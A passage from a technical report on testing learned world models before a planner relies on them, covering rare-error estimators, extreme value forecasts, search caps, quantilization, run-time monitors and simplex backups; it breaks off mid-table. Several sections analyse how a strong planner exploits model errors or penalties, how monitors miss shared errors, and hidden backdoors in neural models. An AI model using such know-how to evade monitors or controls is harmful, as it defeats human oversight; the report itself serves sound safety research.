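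*Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out two experiments to test the rule. The first compares guided and unguided fuzzing of the same programs. If guidance no longer distorts the estimates once the two counts meet, both methods should give similar estimates of the number of reachable kinds. The second uses ten artificial programs built so that the true number is known. The team plans 30 campaigns per program, each lasting seven days, with up to seven more if the counts have not met.

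The paper is a registered report, which describes experiments before anyone runs them, so it contains no results. The authors accept that some programs may never reach equal counts. Until there are results, meeting the condition is not enough reason to end a campaign.

### Predicting the rate in a longer campaign

The discovery probability applies only to the next test. A tester needs to know how the rate of new finds will change in order to decide whether to run the falsifier for another week, or to judge the risk from a planner that will search for years.

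In 2024, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, developed a way to predict the rate for guided fuzzing:

1. Take many stretches of the campaign, each short enough that the search changed little during it.
2. Shuffle the results within each stretch, so that their order no longer reflects what the search had learned.
3. Estimate the rate of new finds at each point in the shuffled stretches.
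4. Plot the rates against the length of the campaign, with both on logarithmic scales. Fit a straight line and extend it.

A straight line on such a plot means that multiplying the length of the campaign by a fixed factor always divides the rate by another fixed factor. If a campaign is finding 100 new kinds of error per hour after 1 hour and 10 per hour after 10 hours, extending the line gives a rate of 1 per hour after 100 hours.

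Liyanage and colleagues tested this on five programs, with 30 week-long campaigns for each. When they predicted ahead by half the time already run, the error was at least ten times smaller than that of an older ecological method on four of the five programs. They also predicted ahead by up to three times the time already run, but only from the 25-hour and 37.5-hour points, because later predictions would have extended past the end of the week. On the fifth program, readelf, the newer method showed no clear advantage for most predictions.

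The method predicts the rate of new finds, not the total number of kinds of error. It also assumes that the line stays straight. If a falsifier first reached a new part of the world, such as deliveries in snow, after two weeks, the rate could jump in a way that could not be predicted from the first week's finds.

### The cost of each further error

When the rate of new finds is inversely proportional to the length of the campaign so far, each doubling of that length adds the same number of finds. In the example above, the search finds about 69 new kinds between hours 10 and 20, another 69 between hours 20 and 40, and another 69 between hours 40 and 80.

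*Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) reported a similar pattern in real campaigns with two widely used fuzzers, AFL and libFuzzer. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer found the same bugs in half the time. But finding more bugs in the same time took exponentially more machines, in some cases perhaps twice as many for each additional bug.

The pattern resembles Christiano's illustration, in which each failure takes twice as long to find as the one before.

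Böhme and Falk's law describes how hard bugs are to find, not how harmful they are. The errors that remain after a long testing campaign are rarer than those already found, but one of them could still injure someone.

### Predicting the largest disagreement

Counting kinds ignores how close each test came to failing. If the disagreement between world model and reference is a number, testers can also ask how large the largest one would be after more tests. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict record floods, addresses this question. It sets a high threshold and describes how far values rise above it. For a sufficiently high threshold, the chance that an exceedance is larger than t is approximately

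(1 + ξt/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. If ξ is negative, the disagreement has a ceiling. If ξ is zero, large disagreements become exponentially rarer, and if it is positive, they become rarer so slowly that forecasts are unreliable.

Suppose the tolerance is 2 metres. In one test in 100, the disagreement exceeds 1 metre, and the excess is exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 centimetres. The largest disagreement in n tests is then typically about 1 + 0.1 × ln(n/100) metres. For 10,000 tests that is 1.46 metres, so a campaign of that size typically finds no counterexample. But the largest disagreement typically reaches 2 metres at about 2.2 million tests, a number a heavily used planner could exceed.

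If ξ were −0.2 instead of zero and the scale stayed the same, no disagreement could exceed 1.5 metres, and the planner would never encounter a counterexample of this kind. The 10,000 tests include only about 100 disagreements above 1 metre, which may be too few to tell whether ξ is −0.2 or zero.

*Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (Baez, Frias and colleagues, 2025) applies extreme value theory to a fuzzer that looks for programs whose running time reveals a secret, such as a password. The fuzzer runs a program twice with different secrets and measures the difference in the number of instructions executed. The team fitted the tail of these differences partway through a 30-minute campaign and compared the prediction with what the rest of the campaign found.

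On nine tests with larger Java libraries, the predictions were on average 33% to 207% too high and never too low. In one, the largest difference was about 28 after 532 tests. The method predicted a maximum of 75, and the largest difference after roughly 14,000 tests was 54. On six of 14 smaller benchmarks, however, the average prediction was too low, by up to 19%.

A single forecast can fail badly. In one example from the paper, after 3,226 tests of a password checker, the method predicted a largest difference of 43 in the next 1,000 tests, with a 95% interval of 36 to 50, but the fuzzer found a difference of 84. For the next 20,000 tests, the method predicted 73, and the true value of 96 fell just inside the interval of 48 to 99.

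The theory assumes that tests are independent and come from an unchanging distribution, but a guided fuzzer violates these assumptions. Baez and colleagues assume that the search settles down after a warm-up, and they resample blocks of consecutive tests to account for dependence between neighbouring tests. They describe this as a practical but imperfect mitigation. They also say the method predicts the worst difference the current fuzzer is likely to find, not the worst one possible, and works less well for pass-or-fail results.

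When testing a world model, a forecast that the largest disagreement will exceed the tolerance within the planner's expected number of plans is a good reason to keep testing. A forecast that it won't is weaker evidence that testing can stop, especially if the model has two kinds of error. For example, we can't use thousands of small errors in friction to estimate how large the error will be when the model fails to represent a staircase.

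### Forecasts at deployment scale

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extreme value theory to predict failures that appear only when a language model answers far more queries than its developers tested. For example, a model might refuse a dangerous request every time in a small test but comply once in a million attempts.

The method starts from a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. This can be measured or calculated even for a query that has never yet produced it. If p is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, −log(−log p) tends to rise in a straight line with log n. The method fits this line to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extends it to larger n.

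Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries succeeds once in 100 million attempts, and the most dangerous of 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of the success rate has halved, from −8 to −4. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase in the number of queries, the most dangerous of 10,000 queries would succeed 1% of the time, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about 10% of the time.

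In one set of experiments, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them on 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the few with the highest probabilities.

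The longest forecasts covered about three orders of magnitude. Deployed models process billions of queries, so forecasting their errors requires extending the line much further than anyone has checked. The method also assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, but Jones and colleagues point out that real attackers may adapt to the model.

A similar forecast should be possible for a world model if the reference includes chance events, such as gusts of wind or pedestrians who change direction. Testers could run each plan many times in the reference and measure how often it causes harm that the model did not predict. They could then forecast the highest such probability among the planner's next 100,000 plans. If the reference always gives the same outcome for the same plan, this probability is either 0 or 1, so there is no trend to extrapolate. Testers would have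 to use the size of the disagreement between the model and the reference instead.

Jones and colleagues compare forecasting with searching directly for failures. A search can find failures too rare to come up in use, but it can miss others if testers look in the wrong place. Forecasting doesn't require looking for particular failures, but it depends on the trend continuing. A testing campaign can use both methods.

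### From the falsifier's tests to the planner's plans

All of these estimates assume that the falsifier keeps sampling as it has so far. The planner samples differently, so it may be much more likely to encounter an undiscovered error.

With 12 kinds of behaviour seen exactly once in 10,000 tests, the estimated probability that the falsifier's next test shows a new kind is 0.0012. If the largest density ratio is 50, meaning that the planner produces some plans 50 times as often as the falsifier did, the upper bound on this probability for the planner's next plan is 50 × 0.0012 = 0.06. Up to about one plan in 17 could lead to a behaviour that no test showed. Over 100 independent plans, the chance that at least one does so could be as high as 99.8%.

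Testers can often get a lower figure by weighting each test separately. They find the tests that contain a kind of error seen in no other test, add up the density ratios of those tests' plans, and divide by n. Suppose two of the 12 tests have a ratio of 50 and the other ten have a ratio of 0.5. The estimate for the planner is (100 + 5)/10,000, or about 0.01 instead of 0.06. This is an estimate, not a bound, and it depends heavily on the two largest ratios, which are the hardest to measure.

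No weighting helps with plans that the falsifier never produces, however low its own estimate falls.

Running the frozen planner on independently drawn goals avoids the density-ratio conversion, because the tests then come from the planner's own distribution. If five of 2,000 such plans each show a kind of behaviour seen in no other plan, the estimated probability that the next plan will show a new kind is 0.0025. The testers have to run all 2,000 plans on the reference, and the estimate stops applying when the planner, the model or the goals change.

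### Deciding when to stop

Fuzzing teams often stop when the search is no longer worth its cost. Liyanage and colleagues give the example of a team that stops when it finds fewer than ten new branches of a program in 15 minutes. That rule is sensible for dividing computers among projects, but for a safety decision, the threshold should come from the risk that the operators will accept:

1. Choose the highest acceptable chance that the planner's next plan shows a behaviour absent from the tests, for example one in 1,000.
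2. Divide it by the largest density ratio. With a ratio of 50, the falsifier's estimate must fall to one in 50,000.
3. Run at least enough tests to measure that. Even a single kind seen once gives an estimate of 1/n, so the campaign needs at least 50,000 tests. If no kind appears exactly once, treat the count as one, as Lee and Böhme do, instead of reporting zero.
4. When the estimate reaches the threshold, draw a fresh batch of independent tests from a fixed distribution, and count how many show something new.
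5. If the fresh batch shows more new behaviour than the estimate predicted, continue the campaign.

The fresh batch matters because the estimate fluctuates. A tester who recalculates it after every test and stops the first time it reaches the threshold will often stop when the estimate is low by chance.

The density ratio largely determines how many tests are needed. Testers can achieve a ratio of 2 by drawing half the tests from the planner's own plans, and meeting the same standard then requires 2,000 tests instead of 50,000. Making the falsifier's actions more like the planner's therefore often takes less effort than running the same search 25 times as long.

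## Limiting the planner when the search cannot match it

Some planners are too strong for any feasible test campaign to match. In those cases, developers can narrow the gap by restricting the planner to what the campaign covered.

### Capping search effort

The most direct limit is a cap on the planner's candidates, rounds and plan length at the levels the campaign tested. For a planner that samples once and doesn't refine its candidates, the cap also gives a bound. Suppose the planner draws N candidates from the falsifier's distribution and carries out the one with the best predicted result. That plan can hit an error only if at least one of the N candidates does, so

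P(E) ≤ N × Q(E),

where Q(E) is the chance that one of the falsifier's tests hits an error and P(E) is the chance that the planner's chosen plan does. If the falsifier hits an error once in a million tests, a cap of 100 candidates keeps the planner's chance at or below 1 in 10,000. The bound doesn't hold for a cross-entropy planner, which draws its later candidates from distributions that the falsifier never used. Its developers have to test it at the capped settings.

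*How Much Planning Is Enough?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a planner's search can be reduced. The procedure runs a reduced search and the full search on the same starting positions and goals, and counts the problems that only one of them solves. It accepts the reduced search once it is very probable that the success rate has fallen by no more than a set tolerance. The table gives some of the results.

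| World model | Task | Share of the full search | Success, full search | Success, reduced search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | Push-T | 50% | 85% | 88% |
| LeWM | Cube | 13.3% | 71% | 74% |
| LeWM | Reacher | 80% | 82% | 82% |
| Fast-LeWM | Push-T | 26.7% | 95% | 89% |
| INTACT | Reacher | 3.3% | 85% | 100% |

In 12 of 16 combinations, the reduced search did at least as well as the full one. In the other four, it lost between one and six percentage points. The right cap varies widely, so developers have to find it separately for each model and task.

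A small experiment in *When More Planning Hurts* (Chen, 2026) shows that extra search can make a planner fail a task it would otherwise complete. Chen replayed 16 cases of Push-T up to the same moment, then gave the planner 4, 8 or 12 rounds to improve its next plan only. It succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 cases, respectively. Both additional failures came from the same scene, so the experiment can't show how often this happens. In one of them, the predicted cost fell from 19.7 to 10.3 even though the outcome changed from success to failure.

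Both studies counted completed tasks, but a cap that preserves the success rate may still let through a rare, harmful plan. A cap also limits each search separately, while the total amount of search across a fleet keeps growing.

### Shortening the plans

A planner that looks only a few steps ahead gets a new observation before its prediction errors can build up. The safe-horizon theorem gives a planning horizon that rules out large inversions, but calculating it requires the model's largest error, which developers rarely know. They can instead run the planner's plans on the reference and set the horizon to the longest length at which, say, 99% of predictions stay within the tolerance.

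Moderately short plans often work best anyway. Planning with the world model in *ProWorld* (2026) succeeded 66% of the time at a horizon of 3 steps, 78% at 5, 74% at 10 and 60% at 20. *HaM-World* (2026) reports that the best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks tested. At 20 steps, performance on three of them was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the usual 6.

A very short planning horizon can make a good model useless. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) ranks an expert's actions against 100 random sequences, for goals 20 steps away. When two models predicted only 5 steps ahead, the expert's actions ranked on average at the 33rd and 37th percentiles, where 0 is best and 50 is chance. On the drawer-closing task, both models ranked them worse than chance. When the models predicted all 20 steps, the expert's actions ranked first every time.

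Developers may also choose a shorter planning horizon than the model's accuracy requires. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), a planner planned 25 steps ahead for goals 100 steps away, although the model's error 75 steps ahead was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves.

The main safety drawback of a short planning horizon is that the planner can't account for harm beyond it. A robot that plans two seconds ahead may enter a corridor too narrow to turn around in. Shorter plans also don't reduce the number of steps the robot takes in the world, which is n in Dalrymple and colleagues' formula, (1 − ε)ⁿ.

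### Penalising disagreement

Developers can train several world models and make the planner avoid plans on which they disagree. A typical score, like the one that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as code, is

Σ γᵗ (rₜ − λuₜ),

where rₜ is the predicted reward at step t, uₜ is the variance among the models' predictions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A high λ steers the planner away from unfamiliar plans, including good ones, and five models take about five times as much computation as one.

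*EfficientTDMPC* (2026) reports that averaging the predictions of several models made a planner less able to exploit an error in any one of them. But penalizing disagreement among the models while the robot was acting, as well as during training, did not improve results on four simulated humanoid tasks.

In one test, the penalty seems to have made a robot less safe. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, simulated a robot crossing an arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, which it could see only partly. The robot collided in 26% of 200 runs without a penalty, 30% with λ set to 1, and 34% with λ set to 5. The rise from 26% to 34% is 16 collisions, so part of it may be chance, but the penalty didn't make the robot safer as intended.

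Wang attributes this to disagreement and danger occurring in different places. The correlation between them was below 0.15. The models may agree perfectly about what happens beside a wall, and the penalty on disagreement then pushes the robot towards the wall because its movements there are predictable. A penalty on the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle cut collisions to 1%, and one from a small network trained on past collisions cut them to 14%. These penalties can also fail, because a model that does not predict an obstacle also gets the distance to it wrong.

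Wang expects disagreement penalties to work better where the robot can observe everything and costs change smoothly. Even so, developers should use real outcomes to check that disagreement predicts harm before they rely on it.

### Staying near the data

Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, object that a disagreement penalty trusts the models to know where they are wrong. They measure instead how often the training data contain each action. Their planner chooses action a in scene x with probability proportional to

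π_b(a|x) × exp(û(x, a)/β).

Here π_b is how often the data contain that action in that scene, û is the action's predicted value, and a larger β makes the planner more cautious. Suppose three actions make up 90%, 9% and 1% of the data, and their predicted values are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. An unrestricted planner always chooses the third action. The restricted planner chooses it 2% of the time when β is 0.5 and 32% when β is 0.1.

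If all predicted values lie between 0 and 1, the planner takes no action more than e^(1/β) times as often as it appears in the data, which is about 55 times when β is 0.25. If the falsifier draws its tests from the same data, this also limits the density ratio. But the limit depends on the predicted values staying in that range, so developers have to clip the predicted values of a model that might overrate a plan by 10 points.

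Kim and colleagues bound the planner's average regret relative to the best possible choice:

regret ≤ ε × ‖α* − α‖ + (predicted value given up).

The model's average error on the data is ε. The weights α and α* are the density ratios of the actual planner and the best planner relative to the data. The first term is large when the model is inaccurate or the two planners differ on actions that the data rarely contain. The second term is how much performance the actual planner gives up by being cautious, estimated using the model.

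They used this bound to derive a test of whether the data support a particular decision. In simulated tabletop pushing, average regret was 0.06 for decisions that passed and 0.38 for those that failed. Their full method reduced regret by 10% to 25% compared with the best rule that scored each action by a pessimistic estimate.

Developers can also use the method to calculate how many more recordings a rare action needs. With 10,000 recordings, ten possible actions and a maximum density ratio of 20, each action has to make up at least 1/(10 × 20), or 0.5%, of the data, which is 50 recordings. An action with 10 recordings needs 40 more. Developers can therefore relax the limit for actions promising enough to be worth trying.

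Starting the search near the training data isn't enough. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) bounds the model's error on a planner's first candidates when they come from the same distribution as the training data, but the bound no longer applies directly once the planner refits the distribution it samples from. Tian and colleagues found on Cube that clipping each action to the range of the data doesn't keep whole plans near the data either.

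### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a different limit in 2016. A quantilizer chooses at random among good plans instead of taking the best:

1. Choose a base distribution of plans with a known, low rate of harm, such as the falsifier's tests or plans by human operators.
2. Draw N plans from it.
3. Rank them by the world model's predictions.
4. Pick one at random from the top fraction α and carry it out.

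If a plan from the base distribution causes expected harm h, the quantilizer's plan causes at most

h / α.

This is because the N plans have a total expected harm of N × h. In the worst case, all of that harm lies in the top αN plans, so their average is N × h / (αN) = h/α. By the same argument, the density ratio is at most 1/α. If the falsifier hits an error once in 10,000 tests and α is 1%, the quantilizer hits one at most once in 100 plans, however badly the model overrates it.

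The drawback is that the planner does not choose its best plan. The table uses the earlier example, in which true values follow a bell curve around 0 and the model overrates 1 plan in 100,000 by 10 points.

| Plan chosen | Chance that it is a badly overrated one | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Random, from the top 10% | 0.01% | 1.6 |
| Random, from the top 1% | 0.1% | 2.4 |
| Random, from the top 0.1% | 1% | 3.0 |
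| Best of 10,000 | 10% | 3.1 |
| Best of 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 1.3 |

Choosing from the top 0.1% gives almost the same average as taking the best of 10,000, with a tenth of the risk.

The bound covers a single plan, so the risk adds up over many plans. At 0.1% per plan, the chance of at least one badly overrated plan in 1,000 is 63%. The planner must also select whole plans, because if it picks each action separately from the better half of the candidates, the density ratio can double at every step and reach 2⁵⁰ after 50 steps.

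Developers also have to keep the base distribution fixed. If they repeatedly retrain it on the plans the quantilizer picks, the quantilizer becomes a slow version of the cross-entropy method.

### Whether a strong planner can exploit the penalty

A planner that maximises predicted reward minus a penalty favours plans whose predicted reward is too high and whose penalty is too low. It will choose a bad plan over a good one whenever the bad plan's extra predicted reward exceeds its extra penalty. Suppose again that the model overrates 1 plan in 100,000, and that several models disagree strongly on 99% of those plans. If the penalty rules those out, 1 plan in 10 million is still overrated. A planner that samples 10 million candidates has a 63% chance of finding at least one.

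In this example, the penalty offsets a hundredfold increase in search strength, but a planner strengthened beyond that can overcome it. The round-trip check showed the same weakness when a longer search lowered its success rate. Testers should therefore optimise the penalised score with a search stronger than the planner's and look for plans that have a low penalty but fail on the reference.

Quantilization is more robust because its bound requires no assumptions about the score. A hard cap on search effort also holds if separate software enforces it and the planner can't change its own settings.

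### Whether a limited planner is still worth having

Operators want a strong planner because it finds plans that weaker planners miss, and every limit described here removes some of those plans. For routine control, the loss may be small. Li and colleagues' planners searched 20% to 97% less with little change in success.

A program trained to generate candidate plans can also replace much of the search. In *CriticJEPA* (2026), the world model only compares the plans that such a program generates. Replacing the low-level search with this method raised success from 72.0% to 84.7%. Replacing the higher-level search too raised it to 86.7% and cut the computation 70-fold. In Chen's tests, a trained planner solved all 16 scenes in under 6 seconds of total planning time, while a gradient search solved 7 in 218 seconds.

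A program that learned its proposals by practising inside the world model may have learned to exploit the model's errors. Limiting later search won't undo that, so testers have to treat the proposals as part of the planner.

The objection is strongest when the planner is supposed to invent something. If human engineers would propose a certain design once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer based on their designs will almost never produce it. Developers can instead run the unrestricted planner offline and test its best plans on the reference. This works for a new bridge or drug, where a single plan justifies months of testing, but not for a car that needs a new plan every second.

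### Monitoring in use

Another approach lets the planner act freely until a monitor detects that the sensors' readings differ from the world model's predictions by more than a threshold. A backup controller then takes over. The backup does something simple, such as braking to a stop, so engineers can verify it far more easily than the planner. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which uses a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre to keep aircraft from hitting the ground.

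A low threshold causes false alarms. A monitor that checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in 1,000 checks will stop a robot about every 100 seconds. Raising the threshold, or waiting for several bad readings, delays the reaction to a real error. The detector in *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026) watches for changes in the effects of a robot's actions and guarantees a limit on false alarms, but not on missed changes. A testing campaign can help set the threshold by showing how large the disagreements are in harmless runs and how early they grow in harmful ones.

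The backup must also take over while it can still succeed. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the backup can keep the system safe from then on. A common rule is to switch to the backup if the system could otherwise leave the recoverable states within one time step. For a robot that moves at up to 2 metres per second and checks every tenth of a second, this requires a margin of 20 centimetres.

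### The simplex design in the first ARIA thesis

Engineers call this combination of an unverified controller, a verified backup and a switch the simplex architecture. Dalrymple describes a version in a note to the first *Safeguarded AI* thesis, in which the verifier checks each action before the system takes it:

1. The system starts in a state from which the verifier has proved that the backup controller can reach a stable, safe state.
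2. The planner proposes an action.
3. The verifier uses the world model to check that, after this action, the backup would still very likely be able to reach safety.
4. If the check succeeds in time, the system carries out the action. The new proof replaces the old one, and the process returns to step 2.
5. If the check fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over. It relies on the proof from the previous step.

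The whole run is safe by induction, because the system takes an action only if the verifier has proven that the backup can return it to safety afterwards. This holds however strong or opaque the planner is. The verifier blocks only the actions from which the backup couldn't recover and those it can't check in time.

Even if the backup is "very likely" to work at each check, the small chances of failure add up. If each check leaves a 1 in 100,000 chance that the backup fails, the total over 10,000 actions can reach about 10%. Some systems may also have no backup available. A delivery robot can stop, but a surgical robot halfway through an operation may have no safe state nearby. A later revision of the thesis requires a backup that is safe in a wider range of situations than the main policy, though it will do the task less well.

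### Errors that the backup catches too late

The check in step 3 relies on the world model. Suppose the model predicts that a car will stop within 40 metres when it needs 52. The planner approaches an obstacle, and the verifier approves each action as long as 40 metres remain. The backup then brakes as designed and hits the obstacle. A strong planner makes this more likely, because it may exploit the model's underestimate of the braking distance.

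*Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "predictive safety illusion" for cases where a confident but wrong model makes an unsafe action look certified as safe.

Dalrymple therefore adds a monitor for the sensor readings the proof relies on. If the car slows less than predicted during ordinary braking, the monitor can detect the error before an emergency. But this works only if the error first shows up in a harmless way. When a laboratory robot mixes two chemicals that the model wrongly predicts are safe together, the first unexpected reading may come from the explosion. If the harm is slow, such as a small toxic dose repeated daily, the readings may match the predictions for months.

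A monitor can also miss the same errors as the model. If both use an encoder that doesn't distinguish wet roads from dry ones, the monitor will detect no error until the car skids. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang and colleagues warn that components that share data and internal representations can fail together. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes the same point about duplicate controllers and recommends different algorithms or sensors. For the car, a separate wheel-slip sensor would be more useful than a second copy of the camera system.

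In the programme's May 2026 thesis, Ammann keeps run-time monitoring as an additional layer of defence. That is reasonable when the system can stop and recover. For irreversible actions, developers need to limit the planner before it acts, or test the particular plan against a reference that doesn't share the world model's errors.

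## What a search that found nothing allows one to claim

After a falsification campaign finds no counterexample, someone has to decide whether to rely on the world model. How much the result should affect that decision depends on the campaign's detection probability, the chance that it would have found an error of a stated kind if one existed.

### Updating on an empty search

Let p be the probability, before the campaign, that the model contains an error of the stated kind, and let d be the detection probability. A search can find nothing because the error exists and the search missed it, which has probability p(1 − d), or because there is no such error, which has probability 1 − p. These add up to 1 − pd. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of an error is therefore

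p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

The falsifier that tried 10,000 random plans had about a 10% chance of finding an error that affects 1 plan in 100,000. If its developers had thought there was a 50% chance that the model contained such an error, finding nothing should lower their estimate only to about 47.5%.

| Detection probability | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
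| 9.5% | 9.1% | 47.5% | 89.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 33.3% | 81.8% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 9.1% | 47.4% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 8.3% |

Getting from 50% to 1% takes a detection probability of 99%. The random falsifier would need about 460,000 plans to reach it.

The rule works only for a stated kind of error. The theorem of Bhamidipaty and colleagues makes it almost certain that a learned model misranks some pair of policies. If p is 1, the formula gives 1 after any search that could have missed the error, so a search that finds nothing can't support the claim that such a model has no errors at all. It can support a narrower claim, such as that the model never underestimates a robot's stopping distance by more than 2 metres, because p is lower for that error.

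The detection probability also differs between kinds of error, and an average would hide the difference. Suppose a testing campaign detects wrong friction values 90% of the time, but detects errors about two robots meeting only 1% of the time. If the developers initially gave each kind of error a 20% chance of existing, a search that finds nothing lowers that chance to 2.4% for friction errors and 19.8% for errors about two robots meeting.

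### Measuring detection with planted errors

Testers can estimate d by planting errors in copies of the model and checking how many the falsifier finds:

1. Make copies of the world model and put one error in each. For example, shorten the predicted braking distance on wet ramps, or retrain a copy on partly wrong labels.
2. Leave some copies unaltered, and don't tell the people running the falsifier which ones. Otherwise they may search harder than they would in a real campaign.
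3. Run the falsifier on every copy with the campaign's settings.
4. Count a planted error as found only if the falsifier produces a counterexample that disappears when the testers undo the change.
5. Divide the number found by the number planted.

Step 4 has to be strict. *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests whether AI models can spot a flaw planted in the design of a machine-learning study, gives credit only for a critique that identifies the altered element, the direction of the change and the reason it is a flaw. A critique that identifies some other plausible flaw goes into a separate category. Similarly, a counterexample that remains after the testers undo the planted change reveals a real error, but it doesn't show that the falsifier can find the kind of error that was planted.

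Testers can plant many errors without needing many more reference runs if they use random tests. Planting an error in a copy of the world model changes the copy's predictions but not the true outcomes, so testers can run each test on the reference once and compare the outcome with every copy's prediction. A guided search needs new runs for each copy, because each copy leads it to different actions.

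A small number of planted errors leaves d, the falsifier's detection rate, uncertain. If the falsifier finds 18 of 20, the estimate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 99%. If the chance of a real error was 50% before a search that found nothing, it is 9% afterward if d is 90%, but 24% if d is 68%. To show with 95% confidence that d is at least 99%, the falsifier has to find about 300 planted errors without missing one.

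### Why real errors may be harder to find

People can plant only the errors they think of, and real errors often survive because nobody thought of them. Planted errors also tend to be large. *SoundnessBench* (2026), which tests whether AI models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones, planted flaws in 100 sound proposals by swapping in datasets and metrics from an unrelated field. The results showed that severe mismatches were detectable. *SoundnessBench* left other flaws, such as missing baselines and data leakage, for later versions.

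Earlier testing widens the gap between the detection rates for planted and real errors, because it removes the easy errors first. Suppose a falsifier detects 95% of easy errors and 5% of hard ones. If testers plant equal numbers of each, they will measure a detection rate d of 50%. But if the model also began with equal numbers, and the developers' routine tests removed 95% of the easy errors and 5% of the hard ones, then 95% of the remaining errors are hard. The falsifier has only a 9.5% chance of detecting a remaining error chosen at random.

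d is close to zero for some errors, such as those that the reference shares with the model, however well the falsifier finds planted ones. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that someone could give an AI model a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. A neural world model could contain such a backdoor.

Testers can make the measurement more realistic by reusing real errors that escaped earlier checks, such as the wrong labels in the Wall data. They can also ask an outside team to plant errors that the falsifier is likely to miss. If the planted errors are harder to find than the real ones, the estimate of d will be too low, which is safer than an estimate that is too high.

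### The rule of three

Random tests also allow a claim about how often errors occur, without any prior. If a share r of plans reveals an error, n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, or about e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n tests without a counterexample, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that

r ≤ 3/n.

If 10,000 tests find no errors, we can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no more than about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a fleet that makes a million plans could still run into about 300 errors.

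Dalrymple and colleagues use similar reasoning when they say that a self-driving car with a million safe miles probably fails less than once in a million miles. "Probably" here means about 63% confidence, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure. Reaching 95% confidence takes about three million miles without a failure.

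The rule requires independent tests drawn from the same distribution as the plans in use. If the planner produces some plans 50 times as often as the falsifier did, the bound rises from 3/n to 150/n, or 1.5% after 10,000 tests. The rule doesn't apply to a guided search, even though a guided search may be much more likely to find an error than a random search of the same size.

### Severe testing

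The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that passing a test counts as evidence only if the test would probably have exposed a fault if there were one. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, Mayo (2018) calls a result that fails this standard "bad evidence, no test". In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) requires that the data agree with the hypothesis and that the hypothesis would very probably not have passed the test so well if it were false.

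The results from the 10,000 random plans were consistent with the claim that the model has no error affecting 1 plan in 100,000. But a model with that error would have passed the same test nine times out of ten. The result is weak evidence for the claim under Bayes' rule and no evidence under Mayo's standard. It doesn't meet even the weak form of the requirement in *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026), which only rules out support for a claim that would probably have passed even if false.

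The same testing campaign can be a severe test of one claim and a poor test of another. The table shows how likely 10,000 random tests are to produce a counterexample if the true error rate equals the limit stated in the claim.

| Claim | Chance of a counterexample at the limit |
|---|---|
| The model is wrong on fewer than 1 plan in 1,000 | 99.995% |
| The model is wrong on fewer than 1 plan in 10,000 | 63% |
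| The model is wrong on fewer than 1 plan in 100,000 | 9.5% |

Mayo also warns against testing a claim only by comparing it with an alternative that is easy to refute. One white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, but it hardly tests the hypothesis that 90% of swans are white. Likewise, a hundred tests that find no errors leave almost no chance that a world model is wrong on half of all plans, but they provide very little evidence about rare errors.

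Selective reporting makes a test less severe. Suppose a campaign has a detection probability of 90%. The developers run it five times, dismiss any detections as faults in the set-up, and report only a clean run. If the error exists, there is a 41% chance that at least one run is clean, so the real detection probability is 59%. Mayo criticises Bayes factors, a common Bayesian measure of evidence, for not reflecting effects like this. The update rule can account for them, but only if the detection probability, d, is calculated for the whole procedure, including the decisions about what to report.

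A claim can also be probable without being well tested. If developers start from a p of 1% and run a campaign with a d of 10%, they end at 0.9%, and almost all of their confidence comes from the starting assumption. A campaign report should therefore give d and let readers apply their own p. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) connects the two by asking whether a test discriminates well enough, given the prior, to justify accepting a result. For an empty search, getting the probability of an error down to a target t requires

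d ≥ 1 − t(1 − p) / (p(1 − t)).

Suppose a search finds no error that a stronger planner would exploit, and we want the probability that the world model has one to be at most 1%. If that probability was 10% before the search, the search must have had at least a 91% chance of finding such an error if one existed. The required chance is 99% if the probability was 50% before the search, and 99.9% if it was 90%.

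It helps to choose the fault before designing the test. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026), for example, uses a test that an algorithm would very probably fail if it were predicting something other than what its designers intended.

### From test results to a safety guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues' bound, (1 − ε)ⁿ, lets developers turn a proof about the world model into a claim about the real world. To use it, they need a value for ε, the largest chance that the model is wrong at any one of the n steps.

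| ε | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
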